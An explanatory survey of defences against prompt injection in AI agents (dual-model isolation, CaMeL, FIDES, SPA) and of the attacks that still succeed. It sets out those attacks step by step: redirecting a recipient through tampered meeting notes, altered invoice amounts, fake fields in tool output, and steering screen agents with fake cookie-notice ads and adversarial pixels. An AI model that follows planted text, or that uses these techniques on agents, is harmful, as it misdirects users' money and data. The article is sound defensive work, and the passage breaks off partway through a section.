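# Attacks that survive dual-model isolation and capability tracking in AI agents

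## How planner isolation and data tracking protect an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a file, send a message or move money. The model receives a user's request, then picks tools and reads their results as text until it has an answer. Much of the text it reads is untrusted data, meaning that it did not come from the agent's user or operator. Untrusted data includes web pages, incoming emails, shared documents and most tool results.

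Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker plants text in content that the agent will read, and the agent's model follows it as an instruction. The model cannot reliably tell the attacker's text from the user's request, because both reach it as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups the problem with older faults in which one channel carries both commands and data. In SQL injection, for example, text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers prevented this by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's text, which works because a database language has a formal grammar. Ordinary prose has no such grammar, and no equivalent separation yet exists inside a language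 model.

Developers have tried training models to ignore planted instructions and using classifiers to detect them. Both approaches lower the rate of successful attacks, but neither guarantees an upper limit on it. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since superseded. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models do better against stock attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injected tasks against GPT-5.5 with no defence around it and recorded no successful attack. They caution against reading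 this as general robustness, since large-scale adaptive testing has found a successful attack on every frontier model evaluated so far.

Another line of work assumes that an attacker can fool any model that reads untrusted data, and restricts what a fooled model can do.

### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, published the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The design splits the agent into two language models and a piece of ordinary software.

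| Component | What reaches it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request and the names of stored values | Choose actions, including tool calls |
| Quarantined model | Untrusted data, with a question about it | Return text; it has no tools |
| Controller (ordinary code) | Everything | Run tools, store results, fill in references, display output |

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which requests one email and assigns it the name `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email, keeps the text in its own memory, and notifies the privileged model only that the fetch has finished. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the actual text, sends it to the quarantined model, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then writes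 a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, which the controller replaces with the summary on the user's screen. The privileged model, which can call tools, never reads the email's text. If the email contains a planted instruction, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot call tools to carry it out.

Willison let the privileged model see the quarantined model's output in one case, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories before passing it on, and a label from a known list cannot carry a new instruction. He called his own solution "pretty bad", chiefly because it complicates the software, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

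### Sending Bob his document

Two years later a team at Google DeepMind found a gap in the pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces their example from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document he asked for. From that request alone, the privileged model can plan to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address.

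If an attacker can write into the notes, they can plant text that makes the quarantined model return their address instead of Bob's. The controller stores that address under the name the plan expects. The privileged model, which never sees either address, calls for the email as before, and the document goes to the attacker. The agent has taken exactly the steps the user wanted, in the right order. The document's name also passes through the quarantined model, so the attacker may be able to change that too and choose which file is sent.

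*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two ways an injection can succeed. It can make the agent issue a call that is not in the plan, or it can corrupt a value that the plan uses. Isolating the planner prevents the extra call but does not protect the value.

### CaMeL: a plan in code, with a record for every value

The DeepMind team's answer, CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), keeps the two models and gives the controller much more to do. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole task as a program before any tool has run. Willison explains the choice of language, a locked-down subset of Python, by the fact that every available model already writes Python well. A simplified plan for Bob's document might read:

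```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here, the quarantined model is a function that takes a question and some text and returns a value. The plan can specify the value's type, such as an email address. The planner writes the program without seeing the results it must handle, so the tool descriptions must specify the form of each result. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions throughout their benchmarks before CaMeL agents became reasonably useful.

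An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then executes the program step by step and makes the tool calls itself. As it runs, it records which earlier values each new value depends on. In Bob's case, `address` depends on `notes`, and `document` depends on `doc_name` and therefore also on `notes`. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the interpreter also tracks conditions, so if the program sends an email only when an account balance exceeds some threshold, sending it counts as dependent on the balance, and CaMeL can block it for that reason.

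In CaMeL, each value also carries a capability, a tag that records its source and who may read it. This differs from the term's meaning in older work on operating systems, where a capability is an unforgeable token that confers rights over an object. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, calls the two fields Sources and Readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

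How this affects Bob depends on the policy. Willison's example rule for email is that the recipient must be trusted. Under that rule, the attacker's address fails because it came from the notes. Bob's real address also came from the notes, so it fails too unless the user has already listed it as known. The tag records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. For an unknown address, Willison suggests that the system ask the user.

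A better policy, which Peters-Gill and colleagues describe, stops an email carrying private data when the recipient has no right to read that data. It blocks the email to the attacker and lets the email to Bob through without asking the user, provided Bob already has access to the document. If Bob lacks access, which may be why he asked for the document, the user has to step in again. Somebody has to write and maintain rules like these for each tool, a burden the DeepMind team acknowledged.

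CaMeL checks each tool call individually, when the interpreter makes it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that it therefore has no natural way to express requirements that span a whole run, such as that whoever opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve or escalate it. A forbidden call late in a plan also stops the task only after the agent has used time and tokens on the earlier steps. Their extension addresses both problems by translating the plan into a finite-state model and checking it against temporal logic rules before any tool runs.

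### FIDES: one step at a time

Planning every action before any tool runs works poorly for some tasks, because the right action may depend on what a tool returns. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planner picks one action, the system runs it, and the planner picks the next.

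Labels carry the security information. Each message, tool result and argument has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. A value made from several others takes the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that still respects all of them. For integrity this means that anything made with untrusted material is untrusted:

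T ⊔ U = U

For confidentiality the join is the intersection of the reader sets. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, a text that draws on both is for Ben and Carol only:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The planner's conversation also has a label. When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares its label with the conversation's. If adding the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner reads the result directly. FIDES compares labels field by field, so it can hide only part of a record. In one banking test, the planner could read the amounts and dates of recent transactions, but their subject lines stayed in variables. The user had asked it to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a large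 payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. FIDES permitted this because nothing untrusted had entered the conversation.

When the planner needs content hidden in a variable, it can question a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable, or inspect the original variable itself. Inspection brings the content into the conversation and makes the conversation untrusted, so later calls that require trust fail their checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies the option to inspect variables as the difference between FIDES and CaMeL, where the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. The paper's own agent, built on FIDES, lets the user avoid these failed checks by endorsing a variable's content when the planner opens it, which means explicitly deciding to treat an untrusted value as trusted.

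FIDES can also limit how much untrusted data reaches the planner. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The quarantined model first gives the planner a yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner queries the quarantined model again for the details, which pass to the calendar tool inside a variable, so the planner learns only one bit. Because a single bit is unlikely to carry a planted instruction, a policy can allow it to influence a consequential call. The team left this feature out of the planner they tested, since most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it.

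FIDES applies its policies just before each tool call. It allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the arguments that matter come from a trusted context. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. For example, a policy for a message tool could require a trusted recipient but accept a message body drawn from a web search. A rule like that would stop the email in the example of Bob's document, because the address came from untrusted notes.

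Costa and colleagues measured how much FIDES's policy checks contribute, using GPT-4o as the planner. After manually reviewing doubtful cases, they counted 152 successful injections against an agent with no defence, 21 against FIDES with the checks switched off, and none with them on. Those 21 succeeded because nothing prevented the planner from opening untrusted variables and then continuing as normal. A stricter planner that could pass variables along but never open them allowed no successful injections even without checks, though it completed fewer of the user's tasks than FIDES did. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

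### Control-flow and data-flow integrity

Peters-Gill and colleagues say an agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a control-flow plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program, written beforehand, that determines which tools run and in what order, depending on the values that earlier tools return. Untrusted data may decide which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one.

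Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data can neither choose the branch taken nor set the security-critical arguments of an action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding property data flow security in their study of agents that operate a computer through its screen.

When an agent runs the same request twice on different untrusted data, control-flow integrity requires both runs to follow paths through the same program. Data-flow integrity also requires them to follow the same path and pass the same recipient, amount or file name, although harmless content such as the body of a message may differ. The attack on Bob's document violated only data-flow integrity, because the agent followed the intended plan but the recipient changed.

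CaMeL has control-flow integrity by construction, but its protection of data flow is only as strong as the configured policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore call an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a given policy if it has control-flow integrity and the system enforces that policy on every tool call. Under an empty policy, this definition requires only control-flow integrity. Foerster and colleagues treat the plan in FIDES as a program that the model writes one instruction at a time. That reading holds while the planner has read only trusted text. Once the planner has opened an untrusted variable, planted text can shape its next choice, and protection depends on the policy check.

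Other authors define data-flow integrity more narrowly. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits CaMeL with fully enforcing it, but defines it only as preventing sensitive data from reaching an unauthorised destination through tool arguments. This definition does not cover the choice of branch. The paper gives CaMeL no credit for what it calls judgment integrity, the requirement that irrelevant material in a document should not sway the agent's assessment of it. For example, a submitted paper that praises itself could still get an undeserved good review without causing any forbidden tool call.

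The formal guarantees also differ. Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled planning loop enforces explicit secrecy, a property that rules out forbidden direct flows of data. It does not cover what an observer could infer from which tools the agent called, or when. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and CaMeL's designers named formal treatment as a crucial direction for further work.

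### What the attacker controls, and what has to be sound

The attacker in this literature writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, such as an email, web page, shared file or database entry. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the design, including the defence, and can refine the attack against it. Foerster and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker can roughly predict the plan, because they reason that a defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot observe the exchanges with the language models but can see the effects of some tool calls, such as a visit to the attacker's website.

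The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The user's request must be the user's own, and the operator's instructions and tool descriptions must be genuine. The attacker must not be able to compromise the planner's model or the code that enforces the policies. Every piece of data must enter with the correct label. The tools' code must not be malicious, although much of the data that tools return is untrusted. Qu and colleagues object that this last assumption no longer fits agents that install third-party add-ons, citing an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 such add-ons. A malicious tool can read a file or contact a server without the interpreter handling the data, and neither CaMeL nor FIDES is claimed to prevent this.

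### The reported cost

CaMeL's main result, from 2025, is on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants injections in the data they read. Narisetty and colleagues report that, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack and an undefended agent solved 84%. No injection inside CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

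A seven-point loss looks small in exchange for a guarantee, and the comparison puts CaMeL at a disadvantage in one respect. Kolluri and colleagues observe that tests of this kind require the defended agent to finish without human help but let the undefended agent act freely, although a careful operator would make an undefended agent ask permission before doing anything consequential. The figure is also an average, and strict rules reduce completion much more on some tasks. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

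Isolation lowers task success even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect in 2026 on a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates to specialists, with each agent running CaMeL under an empty policy. Task success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### The attacks that remain

Several kinds of attack stay open when the models are isolated and the interpreter and tools work as designed.

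- An attacker can change a value, such as a recipient, an amount or the wording of a summary, while every call in the plan stays as the user intended.
- Branch steering supplies false data so that the agent takes a harmful branch its plan already contains.
- A side channel leaks private data through something an outsider can observe, such as an error, a delay or a count of calls.
- Untrusted text can arrive with a trusted label, for instance when a user pastes it into a request or when one agent hands it to another as an instruction.
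- A security policy can permit the harmful call because its author drew the rule too widely.
- A person can approve a harmful call, or endorse a false value, without reading it.

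## Attacks that change a value and leave the plan alone

In the attack on Bob's document, the agent called the tools the user wanted in the order they wanted, but the attacker supplied one argument. This kind of argument manipulation does not need a planted instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice on which an attacker has put their own bank account. The quarantined model can correctly return the account number printed on the invoice, and the payment still goes to the attacker.

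An attacker can therefore set an argument either by making the quarantined model return a value the document does not support or by changing the document so that a correct reading yields the attacker's value. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not prevent the second attack and prevents the first only in some cases.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied a case in which the model follows no planted instruction but misreads who wrote what. A tool result usually mixes fields that the service fills in, such as an email's sender, with fields that an outsider can write, such as its body. Choi and colleagues write the first kind as D_T and the second as D_U. The attacker adds text D_A to D_U, and the attack works when the model behaves as if that text had been in D_T all along:

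LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Here I is the instruction, which the attack does not change, and ‖ means that one text sits inside another. For example, the model mistakes part of the attacker's email body for a separate email from Alice. If the user asked for Alice's figures, the agent carries out that request using the attacker's figures.

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with 935 ordinary injections and 108 data attacks, a new kind that changes a value and leaves the plan alone. Without added defences, 0.2% of the ordinary injections and 49.1% of the data attacks succeeded. A classifier trained to spot injections flagged none of the data attacks because they contained no instructions.

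Isolating the planner with CaMeL's two models, without its policies, reduced the attack success rate to 25.0%. The planner never saw the tampered data, but the quarantined model extracted the wrong value from it and the interpreter passed that value to the next call. With CaMeL's normal policies, the rate was 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced the 23.1% rate to a fault in the released code, which dropped the untrusted tag from values that the quarantined model had extracted, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The rate therefore reflects that code more than the design. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks dependence through conditions, stopped all 108 attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

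It is safest to assume that an attacker chose everything the quarantined model returns after reading untrusted data. SPA, a plan-first agent design that Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, applies this assumption by giving the quarantined model's output the combined label of its inputs. Summarising or extracting untrusted text therefore can't make it trusted.

### What a fixed output type buys

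Most of these designs make the quarantined model return a value of a declared type, such as an email address, a number, or a yes or no. SPA checks every value against a declared schema and ends the task if the value does not fit. This check tests only the form of the value, so the attacker's address passes just as Bob's does.

A type still limits how much the attacker can express. An answer whose type permits N values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight saved payees at most three. A free-form email address leaves the attacker almost unlimited room. Small types therefore protect a planner that has to read the answer, which is why FIDES can show its planner a single bit from an untrusted email.

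However, the number of bits is a poor guide to the possible damage. If the question is whether a manager has approved a payment, a false yes may be all the attacker needs, and a false answer can also make the plan take a harmful branch. A type makes an argument safe only if the operator would accept every value the type permits. A type limited to the user's own calendars probably meets that standard, because the worst outcome is an appointment on the wrong calendar. If the agent is about to attach a salary file, a type that permits any recipient in the company directory does not.

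Restricting a model's output to a narrow type, such as a number, may do little to protect a browser agent. Many browser agents describe a web page to the model as a list of consecutively numbered elements, and the model replies with the number of the element to click. Choi and colleagues found that text in a product review could look to the model like a harmless button with the same number as the page's real "Buy Now" button. The agent clicked "Buy Now" and bought the product, although the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. The number was valid because it belonged to an element on the page. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

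When Choi and colleagues added random suffixes to field names in AgentDojo, the success rate of their attacks fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still worked added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a payment history that the agent then totalled. These attacks did not depend on any particular field, so the attacker did not need to guess a field name.

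The problem is harder for agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observe that a click takes a pair of coordinates, and that the same pair can log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. A policy that checks the coordinates is therefore not meaningful in the way that one checking an email's recipient is. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence of data flow in such agents will be probabilistic.

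### A wrong destination

Tracking works best when the value the attacker changes is a destination, because the operator can often decide in advance who may receive something. In Bob's case, a list of trusted recipients blocks the attacker's address, so the policy doesn't have to judge whether the meeting notes were accurate.

Such a rule protects only the argument it covers. Choi and colleagues also tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. It reduced the success rate of their attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%, blocking those that corrupted an argument constrained by one of its rules. A list of allowed recipients has a similar limit, since an attacker who can influence the choice may still pick the wrong person from the list. This hardly matters when the list contains three colleagues, but it matters more when the list contains every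 customer the company has emailed.

The destination account can also reach the agent long before the payment. In the full version of Girrens and Wang's example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and keep its details. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The attacker's account number now comes from the agent's own memory. SPA stores each value with its label and restores the label on retrieval, so the payment tool's check still treats the account as untrusted on Tuesday. The planner receives only a description of the stored value, such as what it represents and which request produced it.

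### An altered invoice

The destination may also be correct and some other value false. The following case is invented for illustration. A user tells an assistant to pay the invoice from Northside Print, a supplier already on the user's list of saved payees. The real invoice is for 480. Somebody with access to the shared folder, perhaps a dishonest employee of the supplier, has changed it to 4,800. The planner writes:

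```
invoice = read_file("northside-invoice.pdf")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total due?", invoice)
pay(payee="Northside Print", amount=amount)
```

The payee comes from the user's request, so it is trusted. The amount comes from the file, so it is untrusted. Both labels would be the same if nobody had touched the invoice. The outcome depends on the rule that guards the payment tool:

| Rule for the payment | Genuine invoice, 480 | Altered invoice, 4,800 |
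|---|---|---|
| The payee must be on the saved list | Paid | Paid |
| Every argument must be trusted | Blocked | Blocked |
| The amount must come from the invoice the user named | Paid | Paid |
| The amount must be a number no greater than 500 | Paid | Blocked |
| The amount must match the purchase order in the accounts system | Paid | Blocked |

The first three rules give the same answer for both invoices because they use only the payee and the labels. The payee is the same in both runs, and 480 has the same label as 4,800, so any rule limited to those inputs would treat the invoices the same way. To tell them apart, a rule has to use the amount itself or compare it with something outside the invoice.

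The third rule would block an amount that came from an unrelated email, for example. But the user asked the assistant to pay the amount on the invoice, and the altered amount carries exactly the tag the operator expects.

Tests of SPA give an idea of how much the second rule reduces task completion. Before a tool runs, SPA joins the labels of all its arguments with the label of the conditions that led to the call, and compares the result with the level the tool requires. If a payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the Northside call because one untrusted argument lowers the label of the whole call. Girrens and Wang tested the system on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4-nano as planner. With these checks on, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended in a rejection, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool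 that required a higher level of trust.

In exchange, the checks stopped the only four of 949 attacks that had succeeded, all in the banking tasks. That is a small gain for such a large loss, but the test provides little evidence about altered invoices. Its attacks mostly plant instructions in tool results, which SPA's planner never reads, so fixing the plan in advance had already defeated nearly all of them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark only weakly tests values that lie dormant and later become arguments.

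Setting separate trust requirements for each argument might recover some of the lost tasks. The policy would require a trusted payee but not a trusted amount, which would let the Northside payment through. FIDES already allows such rules. They require the system to track the source of each argument separately. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which limits an agent's behaviour using the recorded provenance of its tool calls, describes one way to do this. For every argument, it stores which tools contributed to the value, whether the user's prompt also contributed, and the length of the longest chain of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind the value.

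In the Northside case, the payee's only source would be the user's prompt, and the amount would have a chain of length one. If the assistant had taken the invoice's file name from an incoming email, the amount's chain would have length two. The longer chain is useful because it shows that an outsider may have chosen which invoice the assistant read. Chain length does not help detect the altered file, because its chain is as short as the genuine file's.

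### Provenance is not truth

In the invoice example, the interpreter correctly records that the amount came from the invoice and that the user specified the invoice. The error is in the invoice itself, and a record of a value's path through the agent contains no information about it.

An untrusted label means that an attacker could have written a value, but usually none has. Bob's genuine address carried the same label as the attacker's. A value with a trusted label can still be wrong, as when a user saves a payee with a mistyped account number. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of systems such as FIDES that reason from labelled paths between tools. A rule that flags any flow from a web page into a written report will catch a page that puts confidential material into the report, but it will also flag every honest report based on web research.

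Their alternative, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's logs after the run. It compares the meaning of the untrusted text with the meaning of the final action, and where it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would have acted differently without that text. On the team's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. NeuroTaint locates influence more precisely and could help an investigator identify which document led to a bad payment. It would not distinguish the two Northside invoices, since the amount passes from file to payment in both.

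The usual reply is that an operator needs only enough outside information to catch the errors that matter. The accounts system in the last row of the table provides this information if the attacker can edit the shared folder but not the purchase orders. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order is then an ordinary equality test, which no wording in the invoice can influence.

Checking a value against a second source helps much less if the attacker can write to both sources. Foerster and colleagues tried two such checks for computer-use agents. One compares a screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and the other asks a second vision model whether the first model's answer fits the screen. Both checks rely on the same page, so an attacker who controls part of it can try to make the sources agree. Foerster and colleagues built an attack against each check, using a fake pop-up inside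 an advertisement for the first and altered pixels for the second.

A limit on the amount caps the loss from each false invoice at a known sum, but it does not reveal that the invoice is false. The limit of 500 in the table stops the tenfold increase, but an attacker who guesses the limit can change 480 to 499 and collect the difference. For small regular payments, a known cap may be all the operator wants.

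The remaining option is endorsement, which means raising a value's trust. Girrens and Wang propose a scoped form that does this only after an explicit check. For example, an amount that matched the purchase order could become trusted for this one payment and remain untrusted everywhere else. If there is no second source to check against, a person has to do the check, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that this brings back a human judgment that the attacker can target.

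It is also unclear how much a user endorses just by naming a document. Qu and colleagues say that when a user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to follow a recipe, the resulting actions are authorised within the scope of the delegation. By the same reasoning, a request to pay whatever the invoice says seems to authorise a payment of 4,800. Few users would accept that they had agreed to this, but an agent that has only the request and the file cannot tell whether the user meant to authorise that amount.

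These remedies depend on somebody already knowing roughly what the value should be. They suit recurring bills, saved contacts and orders that the company placed itself. They do little for a first quotation from a new supplier or the price of a hotel room on an unfamiliar site, where the untrusted content is the only source for the value.

### Text that only the user reads

Some attacks never reach a tool call that a policy could check. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's emails, and the summary falsely states that the supplier has changed banks. The agent displays the text and stops. The user, who has full authority to make the payment, then pays the new account through their own banking app, outside the agent's control. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such text-to-text attacks from what the system aims to prevent.

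Tracking can be extended to the screen. SPA gives the display its own required label, as it does other destinations, and replaces any item that fails the check with a redaction marker while showing the rest. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover untrusted data that reaches the agent's final answer, so the zero they measured in strict mode covers a wider set of attacks than CaMeL's original policies address. But a rule about labels has the same problem here as with the invoice. If the display accepts only trusted text, a user who asks for a summary of an email sees a redaction marker, and if it accepts untrusted text, the misleading summary appears alongside the accurate ones.

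Qu and colleagues' notion of judgment integrity is an attempt to say what protection would mean in this case. Let q be the user's question, d the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its verdict, such as a review score or a ranking. Judgment integrity requires that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every insertion δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Qu and colleagues know of no mechanism that guarantees the property. An architecture can keep untrusted text away from the choice of tools, but it cannot keep a document away from a judgment about that document.

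The definition of judgment integrity also leaves out documents that contain false but relevant information, such as a made-up sales figure or customer complaint. A correct reasoner who had only that document would change their answer because of it, so an agent could satisfy the definition and still repeat a fabricated fact to its user.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) provides some evidence that this weakness persists in commercial products. It reports attacks on six agents that answer questions from company databases, four open source and two commercial. The commercial agents resisted many hijacking attempts but remained vulnerable to misleading evidence, and replacing the underlying model changed where the risk lay without removing it. The paper does not directly test a two-model design, but nothing in such a design would help the quarantined model recognise a false figure. It recommends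 that agents resolve conflicting evidence by its explicit provenance rather than by the model's preference for one form of evidence over another.

That advice requires the provenance to be available when somebody needs it, but it is often lost when several agents pass text along a chain. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a framework that stores each claim separately from its source, evidence, transmission history and a status showing whether it is supported. In five-stage pipelines, this preserved the meaning of claims better than passing plain text did, and it reduced unsupported additions. For the supplier's change of bank, the user would see that a single email is the only support for the claim, which is a reason to telephone the supplier before paying.

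## Attacks that choose among the branches the plan already allows

A value the attacker controls can also decide which branch a plan takes. If a plan pays an invoice early whenever the supplier offers a discount, anyone who can edit the invoice can trigger early payment by adding a discount. This attack, called branch steering, needs no planted instruction and adds no step to the plan.

Agents that call named functions, such as one for sending an email, usually have short plans with few conditions. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need many more conditions, which gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

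### Why a screen agent needs so many branches

In a standard screen agent, one model looks at a screenshot, clicks or types something based on what it sees, and looks again. An isolated planner cannot work this way, because the screen may show an attacker's text. The privileged model therefore has to write the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen, which Foerster and colleagues call single-shot planning.

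When a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the planner does not know whether a browser is open, whether it already shows a weather site, or whether a cookie notice covers the page, so it has to write instructions for each case. At each step in CaMeL-NOVA, the design that Foerster and colleagues built, a quarantined vision model describes a screenshot. A second call compares the description with a prediction from the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses that answer to choose a branch, and only then clicks or types.

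Foerster and colleagues compared plans for AgentDojo with plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers and desktop applications. The figures are averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic prompt | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

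Roughly half the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that go unused in any given run, but the agent still needs them. Given three attempts at each of 60 tasks, it completed 11 with the basic prompt and 35 with the full method. Weaker planning models did worse partly because they left out fallback branches. An operator therefore cannot remove the problem by asking for shorter plans, because the branches that help an agent recover from an unexpected screen are also the ones an attacker can steer it into.

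Planning one step at a time, as FIDES does, does not avoid this either, because the planner cannot base its next step on a yes-or-no answer that is hidden from it. To make FIDES usable on a screen, Foerster and colleagues let the planner read these answers. With unlimited questions about one hidden value, the planner might reconstruct it, so they limited the agent to 15 screen actions, 70 function calls and five uses of any single value. With five attempts per task, this version completed 40 of the 60 tasks, against 39 for the CaMeL version. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version.

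### The fake cookie notice

Almost every plan for a browser task includes a routine for handling cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues built their main attack around this routine because an attacker can predict it without knowing much about the user's task.

The attacker places an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice on a page the agent will visit. When the interpreter queries the quarantined model to check for a cookie notice, the model returns "yes". The interpreter follows the plan's branch for cookie notices and queries the model for the location of the accept button. The model returns coordinates inside the advertisement, the interpreter clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's website. The attacker supplied only a yes-or-no answer and a pair of coordinates. Every action was in the plan, so reviewing it beforehand would not have revealed a problem.

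Sites that carry advertisements usually check where the links lead. Foerster and colleagues got around this by first sending the agent to a harmless site with weaker checks, where a second fake cookie notice led to the attacker's page. This works when the task involves visiting several pages, because the plan then allows for several cookie notices. Each search for a notice applies to whatever is on the screen, and the planner cannot tie it to a particular page because it gets no information about which page the agent has reached.

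Their second attack changes the pixels of an advertisement to mislead the quarantined vision model without imitating anything. The user had asked the agent to browse the natural products database on a drug information site. The altered banner made the quarantined model return the position of a link to a specific drug, with a plausible explanation that the drug was a natural product. The team calculated the pixels from the internals of the quarantined model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, so the attack as demonstrated requires a copy of that model.

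How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues rank attackers' goals by the number of false answers each one needs:

- Sending the agent to another website takes one false answer to a routine question. Making the task fail also takes one, which steers the agent into a dead end.
- Moving money takes at least two consistent false answers, for example about the recipient field and the confirm button. The plan must already include a transfer, and the agent must be logged in at the time.
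- Stealing data requires a plan that already reads something private and then sends something out, and the attacker has to corrupt both steps.
- Adding an action that the plan lacks is impossible.

Foerster and colleagues consider plans of the third kind uncommon outside narrow uses. That seems right for an assistant that changes font sizes and looks up forecasts, but an agent that processes a company's refunds has a payment step in nearly every plan. Redirection can also lead to worse attacks, because an attacker who owns the page controls everything the quarantined model reads there.

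### Checking the answer against the page

Foerster and colleagues measured both of the natural defences introduced earlier, a check against the page's underlying code and a check by a second vision model. The agent stops if either check finds a problem.

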